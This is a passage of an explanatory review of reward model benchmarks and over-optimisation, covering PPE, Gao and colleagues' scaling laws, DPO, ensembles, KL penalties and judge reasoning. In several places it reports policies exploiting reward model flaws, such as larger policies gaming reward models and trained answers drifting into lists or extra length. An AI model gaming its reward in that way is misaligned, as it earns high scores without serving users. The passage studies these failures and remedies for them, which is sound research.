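For each prompt, the team used each reward model's highest-scoring answer as the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, the team drew one rank at random and used the answer that each reward model had placed at that rank. The nine training sets therefore differed only in how the reward models had ordered the answers. The team then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

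For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors blindly compared answers from these nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes, which gives about 2,000 comparisons per model. The best policy scored 1216 on Arena's rating scale and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178. A 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, but within the margin of error of about 10 points.

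### Twelve metrics and twelve domains

PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 chat models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single model, so a reward model has to tell apart answers that may look very similar. The benchmark's 12 domains are these five tests and seven groupings of the votes, such as votes on coding prompts.

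| Data | Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Accuracy | Share of individual votes that the reward model's scores match, leaving out ties |
| Votes | Spearman and Kendall correlations (two metrics) | Match between the reward model's ranking of the 20 chat models and the voters' ranking |
| Votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Match between the chat models' win rates under the reward model and under the voters |
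| Votes | Separability | Share of chat model pairs that the reward model separates with statistical confidence |
| Votes | Confidence agreement | Match between those confident orderings and the voters' |
| Votes | Brier score | Error in predicted probabilities, which penalises overconfidence |
| Tests | Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one |
| Tests | Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones at any cut-off |
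| Tests | Maximum score | Best result from best-of-K sampling, for any K from 1 to 32 |
| Tests | End score | Result at K = 32 |
| Tests | Error | Average squared gap between the picked answer and the best one available |

If a reward model's score ends below its peak, that is a sign of over-optimisation, because the model picked worse answers when it had more to choose from. For instance, when InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among answers from Claude 3 Haiku, 56.5% of its picks were right at the peak but only 46.2% at K = 32.

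### Which metrics tracked the human ranking

For each reward model, the table shows two of the metrics, calculated on all the earlier votes, and the Arena score of the policy trained with that model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Spearman correlation of rankings | Policy's Arena score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
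| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on individual votes best predicted the policies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between the reward models' and voters' rankings of chat models had almost no relationship with those scores. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the 20 chat models almost exactly as voters did, but it matched the fewest individual votes, and its policy did no better than the untrained model.

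A ranking of chat models averages over many answers, so a reward model's random mistakes largely cancel out, but in training each mistake produces a wrong preference pair. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests that accuracy may be a suitable metric for choosing a reward model for training, and Spearman correlation for choosing a judge to rank models.

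On the tests with checkable answers, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve were the metrics that best predicted the policies' Arena scores, and mathematics was the most predictive subject. The correlation with Arena scores, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.75 for accuracy on the mathematics test and 0.71 for accuracy on all the human votes.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human ranking. But the team had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the scores covered only a narrow range. The result suggests that RewardBench could not correctly rank the leading reward models of 2024. It is weak evidence about whether RewardBench could identify bad ones, as Malik and colleagues found RewardBench 2 could.

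### Worst-case performance

Frick and colleagues also asked whether a reward model's weakest category matters more than its average. They rescaled the scores in each of six categories of votes to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model that scored 1 in five categories and −2 in coding would have a higher average than one that scored 0 in all six (0.5 against 0), but a lower minimum.

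Using scores near the minimum raised the best correlation from 0.77 to 0.80, and nearly every metric improved similarly. The team's explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. For example, training with the first reward model above could teach a policy bad coding habits despite that model's good scores in other domains. The explanation is plausible, but a rise of 0.03 is weak evidence for it, and the metrics are not independent evidence because they all describe the same nine reward models.

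### What nine policies can establish

With nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Even that range is optimistic, because 0.77 was the highest of the 74 combinations of metric and domain that the team compared, so it is likely to be partly luck. Removing the two Athene models also lowers the correlation for accuracy on all the votes from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of the nine authors had also worked on Athene, though the voters could not have known which policy it had trained.

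All nine policies started from the same model, so the ranking might change with another one. The use of DPO is a more serious limitation, because the reward models scored only answers that Llama had written before this training, never the new ones a policy writes during reinforcement learning. InternLM2-7B-Reward still produced the third-best policy despite its drop in the best-of-K test, perhaps because DPO gave that policy little opportunity to exploit the weakness. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation may need different metrics.

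Arena also supplied most of the training prompts, the votes behind the most predictive metric and the final votes. If Arena voters reward a superficial quality, a reward model that favours the same quality will do well at every stage. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had warned that training and evaluation failures are correlated when both depend on human approval.

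One such taste is for longer answers. A program that always prefers the longer answer matches 59.8% of the earlier votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models achieve. Frick and colleagues therefore recalculated the Arena scores to adjust for length and formatting. The best policy's lead over the untrained model shrank only from 38 points to 32, and the ranking hardly changed. The adjustment does not cover tone or flattery.

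Other developers soon adopted PPE. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) uses it alongside two other benchmarks, RewardBench and RMB. Different reward models led on RewardBench and RMB, and the Qwen team warned against optimising for any single benchmark. *Diffusion Reward Models* still used PPE in September 2026.

### Ninety comparisons with a known standard

To test many more policies, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models instead of human voters in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings.

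For each pairing, the team compared the improvement from training on the imperfect reward with the improvement from training on the gold evaluator itself:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is a policy's average score from the gold evaluator, and π₀ is the starting policy. If training on the gold evaluator raises J by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

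The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. These were favourable conditions for accuracy, because the reward models differed mainly in label noise and shared a starting model with the policy.

Wen and colleagues then varied the test set:

- Writing the test answers with the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve the prediction.
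- For PPO, the most useful pairs set a very good answer against a middling one. For best-of-N, they set a middling answer against a poor one. PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish between better answers.
- Rewriting the test prompts weakened the prediction for PPO.
- Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, though, extra answers brought no significant benefit for PPO.

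The team also considered the case where a reward model's errors are purely random. If the noise and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, accuracy is 75% and each extra point of reward corresponds to half a point of true quality on average. True quality would then keep rising with more optimisation, but by less than the reward. The best-of-N results looked much like this with one gold evaluator. With another, true quality eventually fell for nearly all the reward models, including some of similar accuracy. Their errors were therefore not just random noise, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which kind of error a reward model makes.

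### Designing a benchmark around over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure that missing information directly. They studied 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct final answer provides a gold standard without human judges. Their degree of over-optimisation is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

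Here f is the quality curve from selecting answers with the gold standard, g is the curve from selecting them with the reward model under test, and x measures how hard the selection optimises. A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. If the area between them is 3 and the area under the gold curve is 10, γ is 0.3.

Measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict γ with less computation. They tried 16 designs. The table gives the squared correlation with γ for six of them when the policy is a mathematics model.

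| Right answers | Wrong answers | How the test scores them | r² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | Single pair | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | Single pair | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Single pair | 0.82 |
| One from GPT-4o, in three styles | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | Average of all pairs | 0.41 |
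| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Right answer must beat all nine | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every right answer must beat every wrong one | 0.94 |

The first design, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, predicts almost nothing. The human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while solutions rewritten by GPT-4o average 407, so a reward model can often tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by their style. The fourth design, which follows RM-Bench, does worse than designs with answers from many models, because restyling one answer adds little variety.

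γ itself predicted PPO results with an r² above 0.7. But the test that best predicts γ is not the best guide to PPO. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Requiring every right answer to beat every wrong one suits best-of-N, where only the top answer matters. PPO learns from all the scores, so a test that gives credit for each correct pair can be more informative. Kim and colleagues therefore advise using γ to check a benchmark, without tuning the benchmark to maximise agreement with it.

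They also tested the approach on code and safety, but only with best-of-N. On safety, the relationship was not statistically significant by r², although the rank correlation exceeded 0.6. Open-ended helpfulness, which has no answer key, remains untested.

Another option is to weight a reward model's mistakes by how much harm they would do in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that the weighted score usually predicts the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but that the correlation can still be weak.

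### Predicting what individual users want

Votes and answer keys both apply a single standard of quality to all users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 2,830 pairs built around the stated needs of individual users. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet a user's criteria and one to ignore them. Annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality, though those that met the criteria scored slightly higher.

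Without information about the user, the best accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Given the user's criteria, it reached 98% to 99%. Simply adding the user's past questions and comments made general reward models less accurate, so they need a way to infer what that history implies about the new question.

Ma and colleagues then used six scalar reward models to improve a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. A language model, rather than the users themselves, graded the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The benchmark's Spearman correlation with the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. An older personalised benchmark, tested on two datasets, reached at most 0.14.

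| Reward model | Mean benchmark accuracy | Policy's score after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 |

The untrained policy scored 0.136, so training with two of the reward models made it worse. InternLM2-1.8B, by far the least accurate on the benchmark, produced the second-best policy. Excluding that reward model would raise the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.90.

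Ma and colleagues say the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will affect a policy, but with six reward models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Their narrow confidence intervals apply to each reward model's accuracy over hundreds of pairs and do not make up for the small number of reward models. The PPO runs may also have been unstable, since they had no KL penalty. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.02 on questions about society and culture.

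## Over-optimisation measured with a stand-in for human judgment

Frick and colleagues needed thousands of votes just to compare finished models. Tracking over-optimisation takes many more judgments, because researchers have to measure true quality at many points along each run and repeat the run with other reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human annotators, and many later studies copy its method.

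### A reward model in place of the annotators

The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate pairs of answers to the same prompt, and labelled the answer that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They produced 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

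Any gap between the proxy and gold scores counts as the proxy's error. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected among the policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it selected the correct one, "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

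### Two laws for the gold score

Gao and colleagues describe these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-N, the average gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the measured curves. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is often written with the same letter. Roughly, a larger α means faster initial improvement, and a larger β means an earlier decline.

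For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N, and the standard formula is log N − (N − 1)/N. The following table shows the gain for α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples per prompt (N) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
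| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is 4 nats or about 148 samples, and returns to zero at d = α/β = 4, which takes 24 million samples. A developer who samples 1,000 answers instead of 148 therefore mostly wastes computation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then extended the experiment to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and extrapolated, which is a weaker test because they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula.

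The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) ≈ 2.7 (a KL divergence of about 7 nats) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β) ≈ 7.4 (about 55 nats). The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

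Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to that limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Much of the divergence in a reinforcement learning run therefore seems not to increase the reward, so developers can't take a safe limit in nats from one method and apply it to another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

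### Why the gold score falls

Random error alone would not produce a peak. As in the case that Wen and colleagues considered, quality would keep rising, but by less than the reward. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score is worth

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

points of quality. The proxy is then too optimistic by a constant proportion, and Gao and colleagues link that effect to α.

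Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so most of β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. One such difference is length, as in the HelpSteer3 runs. They had also seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies were less susceptible to over-optimisation. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed, β fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly with size, but for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every proxy, so only β differed between small and large proxies. In the reinforcement learning example above, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raise the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

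More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no equally clear trend in the constants. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data did not help. After four passes over 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on held-out pairs was 0.684, barely below the 0.693 expected from guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.655.

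The experiments on policy size covered only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. The divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both policies.

This appears to conflict with NVIDIA's experience that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in its reward models. Both findings could be correct, because Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to actively manipulate a reward model and warned that the laws might break down for more capable ones. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 90 times as many parameters as their larger policy.

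### The same rise and fall under DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it leads to over-optimisation too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rates served as the gold score.

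Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Under looser constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not eliminate the decline.

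The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support the general pattern of a rise and then a fall more than they support either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is at its minimum whenever those two answers are equally likely, so a policy that splits its probability between them has the same loss as one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability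 onto sequences missing from the training data.

### How much divergence the data can support

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Rafailov and colleagues gave a rule for how far to optimise with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

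where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

Their derivation treats optimisation as picking the best of many candidates. Each possible answer has an independent gold score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about other answers, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM.

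The best of a larger set is only slightly better. On average, the highest of 100 normal draws lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 1,000 lies 3.2 above it, and the highest of 10,000 lies 3.9 above it. The divergence K sets a separate limit, and combining the two gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this bound, with or without noise in the labels.

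They advise developers to increase K in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Whatever the value of p, doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats. More data therefore reliably helps against over-optimisation, but each further gain of the same size takes more additional comparisons than the last.

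To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model that NVIDIA built from Llama. The gold model labelled pairs of answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had written to prompts from Arena. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs, then used each proxy to choose among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any N and fitted four formulas to the results. The table gives R², the share of variation that each formula explains.

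| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. With exact labels, √(log M) predicted the gain significantly better for the proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. In the noisy data, 33.6% of labels contradicted the gold model's ranking.

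Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so part of the apparent effect of more comparisons may come from more varied prompts. They trained no policies and used no human preferences. Their formula describes the best possible use of the data, so it levels off at its maximum instead of falling and can't be used to estimate how much quality a policy loses when it is optimised too far.

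### Ensembles of reward models

A team that can't afford a larger reward model can train several small ones and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. To combine the five scores, they tried the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

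Suppose four proxies score an answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, while a fifth scores it 5.0 because of a flaw in that proxy. The mean is 2.6, so the policy is still rewarded for exploiting the flaw. The minimum is 1.9, and the mean minus half the variance of 1.44 is 1.88.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy. The improvement was about 75% when the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Over-optimisation did not occur in this range with the minimum or the variance rule, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

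Under PPO, ensembles alone only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single proxy needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to do the same, and the policy's final gold score was much lower. Ensembles still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, so their benefit adds to that of larger reward models.

Each extra proxy also has to score every answer, which adds computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving one reward model three output layers, each producing its own score. It reports gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models.

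Coste and colleagues' proxies all started from the same pretrained model, which limits how much their errors can differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and built reward models from them using human preference data. When a single reward model of the largest size chose among summaries, its picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. By the same measure, an ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining reached 90%. Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning five copies of one.

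Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human data it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers, so the annotators had not favoured lists. Training on summarisation doubled the length of the summaries. In a mathematical account by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but not if the members share errors.

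### Early stopping, KL penalties and fresh labels

If quality peaks partway through a run, the developer can keep the checkpoint from the peak, but finding it requires frequent checks against a second measure of quality. The laws are little help in finding the peak because their constants vary with the proxy, the data and the algorithm, and fitting them requires gold scores, which a developer doesn't have.

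Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, although it might be expected to help by favouring improvements that require little change to the policy. They caution that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings, and they switched the penalty off for their other experiments.

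A weak penalty also magnifies the effect of the reward model's errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on the proxy and training on the true reward grows exponentially as the errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker. Their result applies to the exact optimum, which real training runs don't reach.

Developers can also pause training, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this add βd log k to the final gold score compared with a single round, if α and β stay the same and each round covers an equal share of the total distance d. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the gold score rises by 1.2 after a single round and by 4.0 after four. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

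### Rare answers with enormous rewards

In theory, a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the divergence close to zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in quality.

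For example, suppose that ordinary answers score about 0, but one worthless answer, which the starting policy gives once in a million times, scores 10,000. A new policy gives that answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is about 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006 nats. A penalty with a weight of 0.05 would subtract 0.0003 points, and even a weight of 100 would subtract only 0.6. This strategy doesn't work when errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, because answers with extreme rewards are so rare that making them common takes a large divergence.

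Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so better methods might still find extreme rewards.

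Developers can rule out this kind of failure by limiting the range of the reward. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano gives helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, so no answer can score thousands of times higher than an ordinary one.

Kwa and colleagues show that if light-tailed errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell instead. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because some features that lead a proxy to overrate an answer also make the answer worse. But they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

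### How far a gold model can replace people

The gold-model method works well for comparing remedies because researchers can take thousands of measurements by one consistent standard and know exactly where the proxy's labels came from. The method isolates a single source of failure, the proxy's inability to learn its labels perfectly.

Using a gold reward model in place of human judgment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. If annotators sometimes choose answers that only appear right, and the gold model has learned the same preference, the experiment would not count optimisation towards those answers as over-optimisation.

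Comparing a proxy with the gold model does not expose errors that both share. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. They found more cases in which quality fell as the divergence grew when they used PaLM 2. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, so their curves may also understate over-optimisation.

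Like the proxy, the gold model can misjudge unusual answers. In the riddle about holes and water, the answer that the proxy scored highest among 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water through and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. Quality as judged by human readers might therefore peak earlier or later than the gold score, and the uncertainty is greatest at high divergence, where the answers differ most from the gold model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applies the method to generative judges and acknowledges this problem. Its gold evaluator matches 79% of labels derived from readers' votes on human-written stories, but the paper does not take that as proof that the evaluator can reliably judge stories written by a trained policy.

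## Judges that score well on benchmarks and train worse models

Developers can assess a generative judge by counting how often its verdicts match the labels on a fixed set of answers, or by training a policy with it and seeing how good the policy becomes. Malik and colleagues found that the two measures can disagree for scalar reward models. Later studies found the same for judges that write out their reasoning, which researchers can also examine.

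### Two judges with almost the same accuracy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two open judges. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model, while RRM-32B is more than twice as large and specialises in judging answers.

| Accuracy on | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The RewardBench 2 figures are higher than the leading official score of 84.1, but they come from an easier test. Lai and colleagues split each item into three pairs, one for each wrong answer, and left out the Ties domain. If a judge's mistakes were independent, 88% on these pairs would correspond to about 68% in the official format.

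The team then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO on prompts from Arena. Another model had already written a reference answer to each prompt. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. It also earned −1 for any answer more than 60% longer than a short reference or more than 40% longer than a long one.

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of chat, science, mathematics, code and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. The length limit makes simple padding an unlikely cause.

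### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues read the judges' reasoning. They use the term "spurious correctness" for cases where a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. The better answer is sympathetic and gives its advice as a list, while the worse one is cold and clinical. If a judge prefers the better answer because it has bullet points, a policy trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

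Measuring spurious correctness requires a reference explanation for each comparison, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes have no comments, so it justified the label it was given. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each judge's reasoning named the factors that had decided the comparison. RRM-32B's reasoning failed this check in 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 36.7% on RewardBench 2 and 62.4% on the PPE votes. The rates for Qwen3-14B were 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%.

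The team's fidelity score is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasoning are right. It equals the judge's accuracy multiplied by the share of its correct verdicts that have correct reasoning. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B scores 30.6% (0.747 × 0.410) and Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% (0.741 × 0.600), although their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point.

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them, and it gave its own reasoning the lowest failure rates of any model, between 1.6% and 5.6%. People repeated 53 of its checks and largely agreed, but all 53 concerned Qwen3-14B's reasoning on HelpSteer3. A judge may also give a good reason that the reference explanation leaves out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, because several other strong models also have low failure rates.

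Bad reasoning may not be the only cause of the collapse. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that a shared lineage can help in PPO.

### Training the judge on its reasons

Judges usually earn a reward for every correct verdict. Under the *R-Align* method, a judge earns a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and its reasoning matches the reference explanation. During training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b checks the match, because using Gemini would cost too much. Lai and colleagues trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters on each kind of reward, then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy.

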